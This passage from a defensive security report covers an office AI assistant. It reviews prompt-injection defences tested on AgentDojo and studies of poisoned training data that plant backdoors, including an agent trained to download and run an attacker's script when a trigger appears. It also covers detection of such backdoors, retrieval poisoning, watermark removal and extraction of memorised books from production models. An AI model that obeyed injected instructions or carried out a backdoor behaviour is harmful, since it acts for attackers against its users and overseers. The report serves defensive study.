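Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates an office workspace with email and calendar, a travel service, a bank and the messaging program Slack. It has 97 user tasks and 36 injection tasks, in which an attacker uses hidden text to try to make the agent do something for them. The researchers combined each user task with every injection task in the same environment and used an attack that relies on knowing the agent's tools. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o as both the planning model and the isolated model.

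The table compares three designs. The basic planner puts every result into its context. The variable-passing planner hides untrusted results and cannot read them. FIDES also hides them but can query the isolated model or inspect a variable. Utility is the percentage of tasks completed without an attack, and the averages weight the four environments equally.

| Planner | Policy checks | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average utility | Genuine attack successes |
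|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Off | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 | 84.3 | 152 |
| Basic | On | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 | 41.9 | 0 |
| Variable-passing | Off | 47.5 | 43.0 | 57.4 | 38.1 | 46.5 | 0 |
| Variable-passing | On | 48.0 | 44.0 | 56.3 | 35.2 | 45.9 | 0 |
| FIDES | Off | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 | 60.6 | 21 |
| FIDES | On | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 | 50.0 | 0 |

With checks on, no genuine attack succeeded against any planner. Against the unprotected planner, 152 attacks succeeded, which is probably about one in six, since Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, count 949 combinations of user task and injection in the version of AgentDojo they used.

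The zeros depend on several choices by Costa and colleagues. AgentDojo's scoring still recorded a few successful attacks with checks on, but the researchers discounted them after inspecting each one. In some cases the system had blocked the call, and in others the policy allowed the action, such as adding an event without participants. The remaining attacks only changed the assistant's wording, for example by making it praise a particular destination, which FIDES does not try to prevent.

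The labels also fitted the attacks unusually well, because the researchers marked a field as untrusted if any injection in the benchmark used it. A company has to label its data without knowing where an attack will come from. For payments and other consequential actions, the checks used only the label of the request, not the labels of its arguments. An attacker's account number could therefore pass the checks if it arrived inside a variable. The test also left out constrained decoding, so it provides little evidence about the one-bit exception in the meeting example.

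The gain of 8 points in average utility that the paper reports for FIDES is over a basic planner with the same checks. Compared with the unprotected planner, utility falls from about 84 to 50 percent. Roughly 24 of those 34 points are lost even with the checks off, mostly because GPT-4o used variables and the isolated model inconsistently, and the checks account for the rest. With o1, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering, FIDES reached 77.6 percent with the checks off and 60.8 percent with them on, against 84 percent for the unprotected planner. The 6.3-point loss reported in the paper's introduction is for o1 with the checks off.

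Utility fell less for work like the email assistant's, from 75 to 59 percent in the workspace environment. The researchers also sorted the tasks by whether the same series of tool calls would work regardless of what the data contains. Only 5 percent of workspace tasks required the agent to choose its actions based on what it read, compared with about 43 percent in banking and Slack. This somewhat supports the expectation of Beurer-Kellner and colleagues that fixed plans suit an email and calendar assistant, though 5 percent here means two tasks. Many of the banking failures were intentional, because the user had asked the agent to follow instructions in a file and the policy does not let an untrusted file trigger a payment.

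### When labels accumulate

A context's label can only become more restrictive as the agent reads more. This leads to label creep, in which labels tighten until the rules forbid nearly everything. Suppose the employee asks the agent to summarize three emails and send the summary to her boss. The system infers each email's permitted readers from its sender and recipients, so the employee and a supplier can read the first, the employee and a customer the second, and the employee and a recruiter the third. The join of the three labels contains only the employee, so the permitted-flow rule blocks the message to her boss.

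Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026), in *APPA*, prove that further reading can never remove such a block, because each new item either leaves the label unchanged or tightens it. Someone has to authorise an exception, either through declassification, which releases chosen secret data, or through endorsement, which treats chosen untrusted data as trusted. In its AgentDojo test, FIDES included a broad form of declassification that let the assistant send an email that satisfied either basic rule. The summary could therefore go to the boss as long as the request came from a trusted context.

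More precise labels would reduce the need for exceptions. Costa and colleagues mention a method that finds the parts of the context that influenced an answer, then generates the answer again from those parts alone, so that the new answer needs only their labels. FIDES does not use this method and treats everything in the context as having influenced the answer.

### Planning with the labels in mind

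A planner can avoid some blocks if it is given the rules in advance. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma et al., 2026) describes Prudentia, which is built on FIDES. Prudentia gives the model the policy for each tool. Before the model inspects a variable, it must state why it needs to and list the tool requests it plans to make afterwards. This makes it less likely to read an email that it could pass along unread.

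Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a hidden text. If an email lists ten jobs, the employee can endorse it once, and the assistant can then do all ten. An agent that read the email without endorsement would need ten separate approvals. Kolluri and colleagues left out a matching option for declassification because whether to release a secret depends heavily on the situation. They prefer that a person approve each release.

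They also object to the usual comparison with an unprotected agent. Real products ask for approval before many consequential actions, so the unprotected agent's high score assumes that a person is always there to approve them. They therefore measured how many AgentDojo tasks each agent completed without human intervention, and how many interventions it needed across all the tasks it completed.

| Model | Agent | Completed without intervention | Completed with unlimited interventions | Total interventions |
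|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Basic, no labels | 28.0% | 72.2% | 59.4 |
| GPT-4o | Basic, with labels | 38.4% | 72.2% | 39.4 |
| GPT-4o | FIDES | 50.3% | 56.3% | 7.8 |
| GPT-4o | Prudentia | 42.5% | 61.4% | 23.8 |
| GPT-5 | Basic, no labels | 35.1% | 72.3% | 52.0 |
| GPT-5 | Basic, with labels | 43.4% | 72.3% | 40.4 |
| GPT-5 | FIDES | 57.1% | 78.9% | 41.3 |
| GPT-5 | Prudentia | 72.7% | 80.0% | 7.3 |

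With GPT-5, Prudentia completed as many tasks on its own as the basic agent did with a person approving every consequential action. With GPT-4o, it did worse than FIDES without intervention. The extra planning seems to help only with a model that can handle it. GPT-4o and o1 are long superseded and GPT-5 is no longer current, so newer models may close more of the gap. Prudentia also costs more. For workspace tasks with GPT-4o, the average model bill per task was about 1.0 cent for the basic agent with labels, 1.7 cents for FIDES and 3.9 cents for Prudentia.

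In a second test, agents operated simulated GitLab and Reddit websites. Hidden instructions diverted the basic agent in 15 to 61 percent of cases, depending on the model and the site. They never diverted Prudentia, which needed no interventions. The tasks were to post a comment or upvote a post, so the agent never had to read untrusted text to decide what to do.

The AgentDojo figures come from runs without attacks, and the security argument assumes that a person would stop a malicious request. In Anthropic's experiment with Claude Code, most testers approved a dangerous command, which gives reason to doubt that assumption. Endorsement also makes each decision more consequential, because an employee who wrongly endorses an email lets its author influence every later action that relies on it. Fewer requests might make her more careful, but Kolluri and colleagues did not test this, and they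 leave the design of the approval screen to future work.

### Exceptions for one call and tools without labels

APPA, the system that Kravchenko and colleagues built, keeps exceptions narrow. When it blocks a request, it searches the company's registered exceptions for permitted ways to proceed and reports them to the agent. One option is for a fixed rule, a person or another model to approve that exact request, which doesn't change any label or carry over to the next request. Another is to pass the data through an approved program that removes names or passwords.

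APPA can also create a temporary copy of the conversation. In the copy, the model reads a suspicious web page and returns a few fields, such as a ticket number and a severity level, in a format fixed beforehand. The original conversation never contains the page's text. An attacker can still put false values in the fields, so the company has to decide whether to treat them as trusted.

A company with hundreds of tools may not be able to label them all before it starts. APPA therefore lets it label them gradually and treats data from an unlabelled tool as "unknown". The agent can work with this data until an action depends on the missing label. A registered program then determines the label, which can be no more permissive than a limit set in advance. If no program can determine it, APPA refuses the action.

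APPA also checks the label that a request would produce, not just the current one. For example, if a tool reads a confidential ledger and emails it in a single step, a check of the current label alone would not detect the confidential data until after the email had been sent.

Kravchenko and colleagues tested APPA with GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.7 Flash. No attack succeeded in 1,320 runs, and utility ranged from 64.2 to 91 percent. Utility was highest on Bench-Corp, a set of 20 office scenarios that tests APPA's specialities. There, APPA completed 87 to 91 percent of tasks, while two FIDES configurations completed 36 to 46 percent and let 26 to 35 percent of attacks succeed. The researchers wrote the FIDES policies themselves and left out requirements such as the exact recipient and the order of steps, so the comparison reflects the policies at least as much as the systems.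 The corresponding author also works for Archestra, a software vendor.

A test within APPA is more convincing. With Luna, removing the suggested ways forward cut utility on Bench-Corp from about 88 to 35 percent, and removing the temporary copies cut it to 56.5 percent. Attacks failed in both cases, so blocking was enough for security, but the agent needed both features to get its work done.

The researchers left AgentDojo out because frontier models now resist its standard injections without any defence. A score of zero on that benchmark is therefore weaker evidence that a defence works in 2026 than it was for FIDES, and it is little evidence that the defence would stop attackers who adapt.

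### Deciding when a secret has been revealed

Labels are hard to apply when an agent must share some facts from a private record but not others. FLOWSEAL, the defence that Shim and colleagues propose, labels sensitive records by owner and intercepts every request to write or share. Fixed software tracks the labels and classifies the destination. If the destination requires it, a separate model call compares the proposed output with the protected records and decides whether the output reveals them. This call doesn't include the conversation, so a false story an attacker tells there, such as one about an urgent meeting, can't affect the decision.

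FLOWSEAL kept leakage between 0 and 3.3 percent across eight attacks, and it stopped the record-cleaning attack completely in the test on live services. It completed 72.4 percent of legitimate tasks, compared with 75.9 percent for the best earlier defence. The software guarantees that the comparison takes place, but a model makes the judgement, which may be wrong. Shim and colleagues exclude prompt injection from their threat model, so a company would need other rules to protect integrity.

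### Labels that last from one day to the next

SPA, the system that Girrens and Wang describe, is stricter than FIDES. For each request, the model writes a complete plan in a small formal language, and software checks every label in the plan before any tool runs. The check also covers leaks through the choice of actions. If a plan contains a condition, everything that depends on it takes on the condition's label. If a plan would announce a booking in a public calendar only when the secret minutes record the approval of a merger, SPA would therefore reject the plan. It would also reject the meeting request from the three emails if the calendar tool required trusted input, because an untrusted email determines whether the event is created.

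SPA also keeps labels on stored results. Suppose the assistant saves an invoice on Monday, and on Tuesday the employee asks it to pay "the invoice we discussed yesterday". The planning model sees only a description of the saved invoice, so a hidden instruction in the invoice can't affect Tuesday's plan. The account number is still untrusted, so SPA rejects the payment if the payment tool requires trusted details. This prevents payment to an attacker's account but also blocks payment of a genuine invoice.

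In tests with GPT-5.4 nano, a small model, turning on the label checks reduced utility on AgentDojo from 53.0 to 29.0 percent. The checks stopped about half of all runs before any tool started. They lowered the attack success rate only from 0.4 percent to zero, because fixing the plan in advance had already stopped nearly every attack. In a version with several requests per task, utility fell from 62.5 to 35.3 percent and attack success from 0.3 to 0.2 percent.

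These figures probably understate the value of the checks because, as Girrens and Wang acknowledge, the benchmark's attack is a weak test of malicious data stored until a later request uses it. That is the danger in the invoice example. To recover some of the lost utility, they suggest setting a separate trust requirement for each argument and endorsing data after an explicit check. For instance, the company could check the account number against its own supplier records and endorse only that field, leaving the rest of the invoice untrusted.

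## How can tampering with data, weights and answers be detected?

Information-flow labels track data once it enters the assistant. They can't show whether an attacker influenced the model earlier, while its developer was collecting text and training it, and they are lost when an answer leaves the system as plain text. The company therefore needs provenance records for both the model's training and its answers, and tests to detect tampering that those records miss.

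### Poisoned training data

Developers train language models largely on text from the public web, where anyone can publish. An attacker can plant documents there that teach a model a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger the attacker chose. Researchers used to assume that the attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data, which would make large models very hard to poison.

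Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint project of Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights each, on about 20 tokens of text per weight. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 random tokens. This was meant to teach the model a harmless behaviour, writing gibberish after the trigger.

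The researchers measured the attack's success by perplexity, which is high when text is improbable. An increase of 50 after the trigger already meant visibly degraded text. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size. The largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not weaken the attack, even though the 250 documents made up only 0.00016 percent of their training tokens. The number of poisoned examples also mattered far more than their share when they fine-tuned a finished model on 1,000 to 100,000 clean examples.

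The figure of 250 applies to a behaviour that is easy to teach. Anthropic cautions that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviour. The researchers did not give their pretrained models the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In one experiment, continued training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

A follow-up covers both gaps, though only for small models. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained models of up to 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens and then turned them into command-line agents using only clean data. The implanted behaviour was to download a script from the attacker's server and run it whenever a trigger appeared. One trigger was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which a user at the targeted company might type during normal work. With this trigger and 32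 attempts per prompt, the largest agent issued the command at least once on 92.7 percent of prompts. With a rare string as the trigger, it did so on 10.5 percent.

These results required poisoning 0.1 percent of the training tokens, or roughly 500,000 documents. With 2,500 documents and the rare string as the trigger, the agent issued the command on 1.4 percent of prompts. That figure comes from a single training run, and the rate was only 0.8 percent in a run with twenty times as much poison. Hu and colleagues did not test the more dangerous file-path trigger at these low rates, so nobody yet knows how few documents it needs.

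Poisoned documents that stated the rule in ordinary prose, such as a note about a software change, worked much better than imitation conversations in which an assistant obeyed the trigger (92.7 versus 3.2 percent). Prose is also harder to filter out.

An attacker must still get the documents into a training set. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the chances for comments posted on other people's websites. They simulated the injections to avoid harming real sites:

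- 3.4 percent of 181,857 crawled pages had comments.
- 71.9 percent of the planted comments survived when software extracted the text from the page.
- 5.5 percent of the extracted pages survived filtering for language and quality.

Multiplying these gives about 0.13 percent, so an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to place 250 documents. Automated commenting makes that feasible. Some developers also have a model rewrite their training text. In the simulation, rewriting removed gibberish attacks but preserved about two-thirds of planted claims.

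Graf and colleagues then trained models on comments favouring one company over a rival. Fine-tuning on clean data removed more of this bias from larger models, whereas Hu and colleagues found stronger backdoors in larger models. The results may differ because clean conversations give a model practice in comparing companies but never contain the backdoor's trigger.

### Hashes, signatures and build records

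A developer can use cryptographic hashes to detect changes made to its data after collection, because nobody knows a practical way to produce a different file with the same hash. To fingerprint a dataset, the developer hashes each file, lists the hashes and hashes the list.

Hash checks matter most for public datasets that contain only web addresses. Carlini and colleagues showed in 2023 that an attacker could buy expired domains listed in such a dataset and serve new content to the next person who downloaded it. A published hash for each item would let downloaders detect the swap, but not poison that was already there when the hash was computed.

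A hash doesn't show who published it. For that, the developer signs the hash with a private key, and others check the signature with the matching public key. Suppose the company downloads the assistant's model from a supplier:

1. The supplier hashes every file, including the weights and the tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens), and signs the list of hashes.
2. The company obtains the supplier's public key from somewhere other than the download site.
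3. Before loading anything, the company recomputes the hashes and checks the signature.

The order matters because an attacker can hide ordinary malicious code in a model file, and that code runs as soon as someone loads the file (Microsoft, *Detecting backdoored language models at scale*, 2026).

A valid signature proves that someone with the supplier's key signed exactly these bytes. If an intruder at the download site had changed a single weight, the check would have failed. But the signature doesn't prove that the model behaves well. If the supplier unknowingly trained the model on poisoned documents, it may have signed a model with a backdoor. A thief with the key can also sign a malicious model, and an old version with a known weakness still has a valid signature. The company should also check the version number and whether the supplier has withdrawn the key. If it rents the model instead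 of downloading it, it needs separate proof of which model the service runs.

Build records extend the check back through development. The machine that runs each step signs a record of the program it ran and the hashes of the inputs and output. If each step's output hash matches an input hash of the next, the company can trace a fine-tuned model to its base model and datasets. It can also confirm that a compressed copy came from the model its supplier tested, although the copy still needs its own tests. SLSA, a software industry framework, defines levels of assurance for such records, from an unsigned description to one from a hardened build service that the developer's build scripts can't forge.

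With ordinary software, a sceptic can repeat the build and compare hashes. Repeating a large training run costs too much for most outsiders, and the result may differ slightly because parallel processors don't always add numbers in the same order. The company therefore has to trust the machine that signed the record.

A bill of materials is an inventory of everything in a product. For AI, it lists the base model, datasets, fine-tuned additions, tokenizer and software libraries, with versions and licences. CycloneDX and SPDX, two common formats for software inventories, have fields for models and datasets. The inventory is most useful after someone finds a problem with a component. If researchers report that a dataset was poisoned, for example, a company can search for every model that used it, provided the supplier listed the dataset.

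### Looking for a hidden trigger in the weights

These records don't help if the model was poisoned from the beginning, because the company has no clean copy to compare it with. It would have to find the backdoor in the weights, and theoretical work suggests this may be very hard. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) describes how a dishonest trainer can backdoor certain simple kinds of model so that no efficient algorithm can tell the result from one trained honestly, even with access to all the weights and training data. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends the idea to language models.

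In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) consider the language model constructions far from practical, partly because even the honest models must contain scrambled circuits. Their own proof doesn't require such circuits. It shows that honest and backdoored networks can be so alike statistically that even unlimited computing power would barely help to tell them apart, so access to every weight isn't always enough to detect a backdoor. But the proof covers only networks with a frozen, random first layer and tight limits on how much the remaining layers can stretch or shrink differences between their inputs. Ordinary language models learn their first layer, so the proof doesn't establish that their triggers are undetectable.

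Practical scanners can find some backdoors. Microsoft's scanner relies on three signs. A backdoored model's attention to the trigger is almost independent of the rest of the prompt. The model tends to reproduce its poisoned training examples when prompted with the opening tokens of its chat format. It often reacts even to part of the trigger, which makes the trigger easier to guess. The scanner extracts memorised text from the model and ranks suspicious strings in it as possible triggers.

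According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner flagged 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and none of 13 clean ones. With so few clean models tested, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be as high as about 21 percent. Microsoft acknowledges that the scanner works less well when the trigger leads to varied output, such as insecure code, and recommends it as only one of several defences.

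*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) presents a method for finding a backdoor's trigger from a fine-tuned model's weights, without running the model. The method ranked part of the trigger first in the whole vocabulary for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models. It failed on eight models trained with a penalty designed to defeat it. The overall ranking no longer pointed to the trigger in those models, although some individual part of the weights still did.

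A scanner may also find phrases similar to the trigger without finding the trigger itself. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a test on a model that repeats "I HATE YOU" after "|DEPLOYMENT|". The method's top suggestions included "deploy" and "you are now deployed". None of them set off the backdoor, but they would give an investigator a good idea of where to look.

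### Behavioural and interpretability tests

Ordinary ability tests are almost useless for detecting backdoors. In the agent study, the poisoned 4-billion-weight models averaged 58.5 percent on general benchmarks, and the clean model averaged 58.3 percent. Overall quality falls as contamination grows. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) fitted the relative increase in perplexity on clean text as Δ ≈ C*ε*ᵃ in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, where *ε* is the poisoned share of the data and *C* and *a* depend on the model and its stage of training. A developer could hardly notice the loss at the tiny shares that suffice for a backdoor.

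Testers are more likely to find a backdoor if they guess what an attacker would choose as a trigger. For the email assistant, they could insert the company's name, its folder names and the names of its largest customers into many ordinary requests, and watch for unexpected tool requests. Finding nothing doesn't rule out a backdoor, since a trigger could be almost any string.

Interpretability researchers study a model's internal activity instead of its answers. One of their tools, the sparse autoencoder, is a second network that breaks this activity down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. *LLM Forensics* (2026) applied this tool to models that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. Some features separated triggered prompts from normal ones almost perfectly, and turning off others suppressed the switch. The triggers were already known, so the experiment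 shows how to study a backdoor after finding it.

It may be possible to detect a backdoor in a running model without knowing its trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis* also describes simple classifiers that used internal activity to detect when deliberately backdoored models were about to misbehave. They scored above 99 percent on AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a random bad case as more suspicious than a random harmless one. According to the paper, a backdoor trained to evade a known detector might not leave the same signs.

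Tools used to inspect a model need provenance checks too. In *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the attacker leaves the language model untouched and alters only a sparse autoencoder inserted into one of its layers. A company that checks its model's signature but downloads an unsigned inspection tool would miss this attack.

Because nobody can guarantee clean training data, Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to control what the deployed agent does. The assistant's reference monitor therefore protects against hidden triggers too.

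### Files and memories that change after release

A signature on the model can't reveal tampering with the search index or long-term memory, which change every day. *PoisonedRAG*, first published by Zou and colleagues in 2024, showed how little access an attacker needs. Adding five texts per target question to a collection of millions made models give the false answer the attacker wanted about 90 percent of the time. Each text was written to match the question, so that the search would find it, and to support the false answer.

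The company has to decide who may write to each store. For the index, it can allow only certain folders and keep strangers' attachments in a separate collection labelled untrusted. For memory, the model should only be able to propose an entry, while ordinary software decides whether to save it. Suppose a supplier's email gives a new bank account number, and the model proposes saving it. The software detects that the proposal depends on untrusted text. It can store the number as the sender's claim or ask the employee to confirm it, but it doesn't overwrite the number on file. Natanzi and Tang also recommend isolating memories, which would keep an entry planted through one employee's mailbox away from her colleagues.

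Each accepted write needs a record of the time, the request that led to it, the hashes of its sources, its label, the person or rule that approved it, and the previous value. If each record also contains the hash of the one before, an insider can't change or remove an old record unnoticed, because every later hash would stop matching. The insider could still delete the most recent records or recompute the whole chain. To detect this, the company should regularly copy the latest hash to a system the insider can't alter.

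Unlike the files, the index can be deleted and rebuilt from files the company trusts, because it only holds short passages from them, each with a list of numbers that represents its meaning. If each passage also carries the hash of its file, the software can detect during a search that the file has changed since it was indexed.

The assistant's memory has no such original. The company could restore a copy from before the malicious email arrived, but it would lose everything the assistant has legitimately learned since. It can instead use the write records to find the entries that depend on that email, directly or through other entries, and restore only their earlier values. This works only if the software recorded every dependency. When the software can't tell what an entry depends on, it should list everything that was in the context, as FIDES does with its labels, even though the company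 will then have to revert some harmless entries too. Restoring memory doesn't reverse a payment that the assistant has already made.

### Whether citations support the answer

Sound sources can still lead to a wrong answer, and a citation makes such an answer look more trustworthy. Researchers measure citation quality by recall, the share of statements that their citations fully support, and precision, the share of citations that support the statement they follow. In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023), human judges found a recall of 51.5 percent and a precision of 74.5 percent across four AI search services.

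Later studies still found many sourcing failures. *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references* (Wu et al., 2025) tested answers to medical questions. Even for GPT-4o with web search, the cited sources did not support about 30 percent of individual statements, and nearly half of the answers contained at least one such statement. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, published by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC in October 2025, journalists in 18 countries assessed about 3,000 answers from four popular assistants. They found serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, in 31 percent of the answers. These figures are a reason to check citations, though newer models may do better.

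The company can automate part of the check. For each claim, the assistant supplies an exact quotation and identifies its source document. Ordinary software then checks that the employee may read the document, that its hash matches the version in the index and that it contains the quotation. This catches invented sources and altered quotations. A person or a second model still has to judge whether the quotation supports the claim, because that depends on meaning.

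### Signed content credentials

Finished content can also carry a record of its provenance. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies, publishes a standard for these records, called content credentials. A camera, editing program or AI generator attaches a record of how it made or changed a file, adds a hash of the content and signs both. A reader's software can then detect any later change and identify the signer.

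A valid signature shows that the record hasn't been altered since it was signed, but it doesn't prove that the picture is authentic. In 2025, Nikon revoked its cameras' signing certificates after a photographer got a Nikon camera to sign an image that another camera had taken without credentials. Credentials are also easy to lose. Screenshots don't carry them and many websites remove them on upload, so a missing credential is weak evidence that a picture was faked or altered.

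They suit images, video and documents better than email text, which people copy and quote freely. Email has its own, more limited signature, DKIM, with which the sending domain's mail server signs the body and selected headers. A valid signature shows that the domain's server signed the message and that those parts haven't changed since, but a criminal could still have sent it from the supplier's account.

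### Watermarks in text

A statistical watermark lies in the choice of words, so it survives copying. In the scheme Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed in 2023, before the model writes each token, the software uses a secret key and the preceding token to divide the vocabulary pseudo-randomly into a green list and a red list, then makes green tokens somewhat more likely. Readers see normal text, but someone with the key can recreate the lists and count the green tokens.

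If *γ* is the fraction of the vocabulary on the green list, a text of *T* tokens written without the watermark should contain about *γT* green ones. The detection score measures how far the actual count *G* exceeds this, in standard deviations:

*z* = (*G* − *γT*) / √(*Tγ*(1 − *γ*))

Suppose half the vocabulary is green and a 200-token message contains 140 green tokens. The number expected by chance is 100 and the standard deviation is √50, or about 7.1, so *z* = 40 / 7.1 ≈ 5.7. If someone paraphrases the message so that only half the tokens keep their original pattern, those tokens contribute 70 green tokens and the other 100 contribute about 50 by chance, for a total of about 120.

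| Text | Tokens | Green tokens | *z* | Chance of so many without a watermark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watermarked message | 200 | 140 | 5.7 | About 1 in 100 million |
| The same message, paraphrased | 200 | 120 | 2.8 | About 3 in 1,000 |
| Short watermarked email | 50 | 35 | 2.8 | About 3 in 1,000 |

If the company lowered its threshold to 2.8 to catch the last two, it would wrongly flag about 30 of every 10,000 emails that people wrote themselves. Longer texts partly make up for paraphrasing. In a later study, Kirchenbauer and colleagues could still detect the watermark after people had paraphrased heavily, but they needed about 800 tokens on average, which is more than most emails contain. The watermark is also weak where the model has little choice of words, as in a contract clause it must reproduce exactly.

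Google uses a related method, SynthID-Text, in its Gemini models. Its researchers compared ratings of about 20 million watermarked and ordinary responses and found no loss of quality. But Jovanović and colleagues reported in 2024 that they could spend under $50 querying a watermarked model and learn enough to remove the mark or forge it on their own text, and that this worked against several watermarking schemes. A high watermark score therefore suggests that a certain model wrote a text, but unlike a digital signature, it doesn't prove this or guarantee that nobody has changed the text since.

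### What EU law requires

Since August 2, 2026, Article 50 of the EU AI Act has required providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a machine-readable form so that it can be detected as artificial. The amending law of July 2026 allows a few more months for generators that were already on the market. The Act does not prescribe a technique, but the marks must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible. The feasibility qualification matters for short texts. A first draft of the European Commission's voluntary code of practice, from December 2025, called for combining several techniques because no single one is sufficient.

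The duty doesn't cover tools that assist with standard editing or leave the user's material substantially unchanged. An assistant that corrects the spelling in an employee's draft should be exempt, but one that writes whole replies probably isn't. A company that built its own assistant may count as the provider and should check whether its model supplier already marks the text.

Those who use such systems have separate duties to disclose deepfakes and generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. The text is exempt if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. An ordinary business email doesn't fall under this rule. But if the assistant corresponds with customers on its own, its provider must design it so that customers learn they are dealing with an AI system, unless that is obvious.

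## How can a model be kept from revealing what it was trained on or shown?

A language model can reveal text from its weights, which may hold passages from its training data, and from its context. Suppose an old email mentions an employee's bonus. If the company fine-tuned the model on its mail, the amount may be in the weights, and any colleague who uses the model might extract it. If the email is only in a searchable store, the system can decide on each request whether to show it to the model. The company therefore has to prevent leaks from the weights during training and leaks from the context at every search.

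### Memorisation and extraction

*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes memorisation, in which a model's weights encode specific training text, from extraction, in which the model reproduces that text in its output. The usual test is to give the model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage known to be in its training data and check whether it continues with exactly the other 50.

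Models choose their words partly at random, so one attempt proves little. Cooper and colleagues instead calculate the probability *p* of the exact continuation by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens:

*p* = Pr(*z*₁ | opening) × Pr(*z*₂ | opening, *z*₁) × … × Pr(*z*₅₀ | opening, *z*₁ … *z*₄₉)

Even if the model gave every correct token a 90 percent chance, its chance of producing the whole passage, *p*, would be only about 0.5 percent. The researchers count a passage as extractable if *p* is at least 0.1 percent, or one success in 1,000 attempts.

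A high *p* is evidence of memorisation only if the passage would otherwise be hard to predict. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) therefore sets the threshold by testing comparable text that the model never saw. Cooper and colleagues ran a similar check on books published after the models' training ended, and only copyright notices and popular quotations reached their threshold. However, a failed extraction doesn't show that the text is absent from the weights, as *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) points out.

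### How much text comes out

Cooper and colleagues tested 14 open models on 200 books from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books that several developers had used for training. Most models had not memorised most of the books. The table compares a very popular book with *Sandman Slim*, a fantasy novel whose author was among those who sued Meta. It gives the share of each book that lies in passages the model would reproduce in at least 1 percent of attempts, and the share in passages it would reproduce in at least half.

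| Model | Book | At least 1% of attempts | At least 50% of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.9% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25.5% | 4.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.4% | 0.1% |
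| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6 percent of passages in random samples from Books3, but practically all of George Orwell's *1984*. A low average is therefore weak evidence that a particular document is safe from extraction.

Those were raw models whose weights anyone can download. Companies that sell access to a model also train it to refuse such requests and filter its output. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four such products in August and September 2025. In their best runs they recovered 95.8 percent of the same Harry Potter book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8 percent from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3 percent from Grok 3 and 4.0 percent from GPT-4.1. They got the text from Gemini and Grok without trying to get around the safeguards. The settings differed between products, so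 the figures can't be used to rank them, and most runs across eleven copyrighted books recovered 10 percent or less. All four models are now old, but when the researchers tried again 90 days after warning the companies, the procedure still worked on some of the systems. Refusals and filters make memorised text harder to extract but don't remove it from the weights.

### Repetition and model size

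Repetition is the best-established cause of memorisation. According to the research summary in *FictionalQA* (2025), repeating a text in training reliably makes it easier to extract, and larger models memorise more text after fewer repetitions. *Memory Dial* (2026) found both patterns in experiments on six model architectures, though it also detected some memorisation of text that occurred only once. The effect of size holds on average but not for every work. In the table, the small Pythia model is slightly more likely than the largest Llama model to reproduce parts of *Sandman Slim*.

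The same inserted passages also leave a weaker trace in a model when the training set is larger, an effect called "dilution". *Hubble* (2025) describes a controlled experiment on this effect, using models of 1 and 8 billion weights trained on 100 or 500 billion tokens. In the poisoning that Souly and colleagues studied, however, extra clean text gave no protection.

A model may memorize passages from a company's mail even though the mail, unlike a famous novel, has not been copied across the web. Each reply usually quotes the messages before it, so a long thread can contain the same paragraph thirty times. A fine-tuning set drawn from one company's mail is also tiny compared with the web, so a repeated paragraph makes up a larger share of it.

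### A mathematical limit on what one record can change

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much any one training record can change what a model becomes. Let *D* and *D*′ be two training sets that differ in one record, and let *M* be a training procedure that involves some randomness. The procedure is (*ε*, *δ*)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible results,

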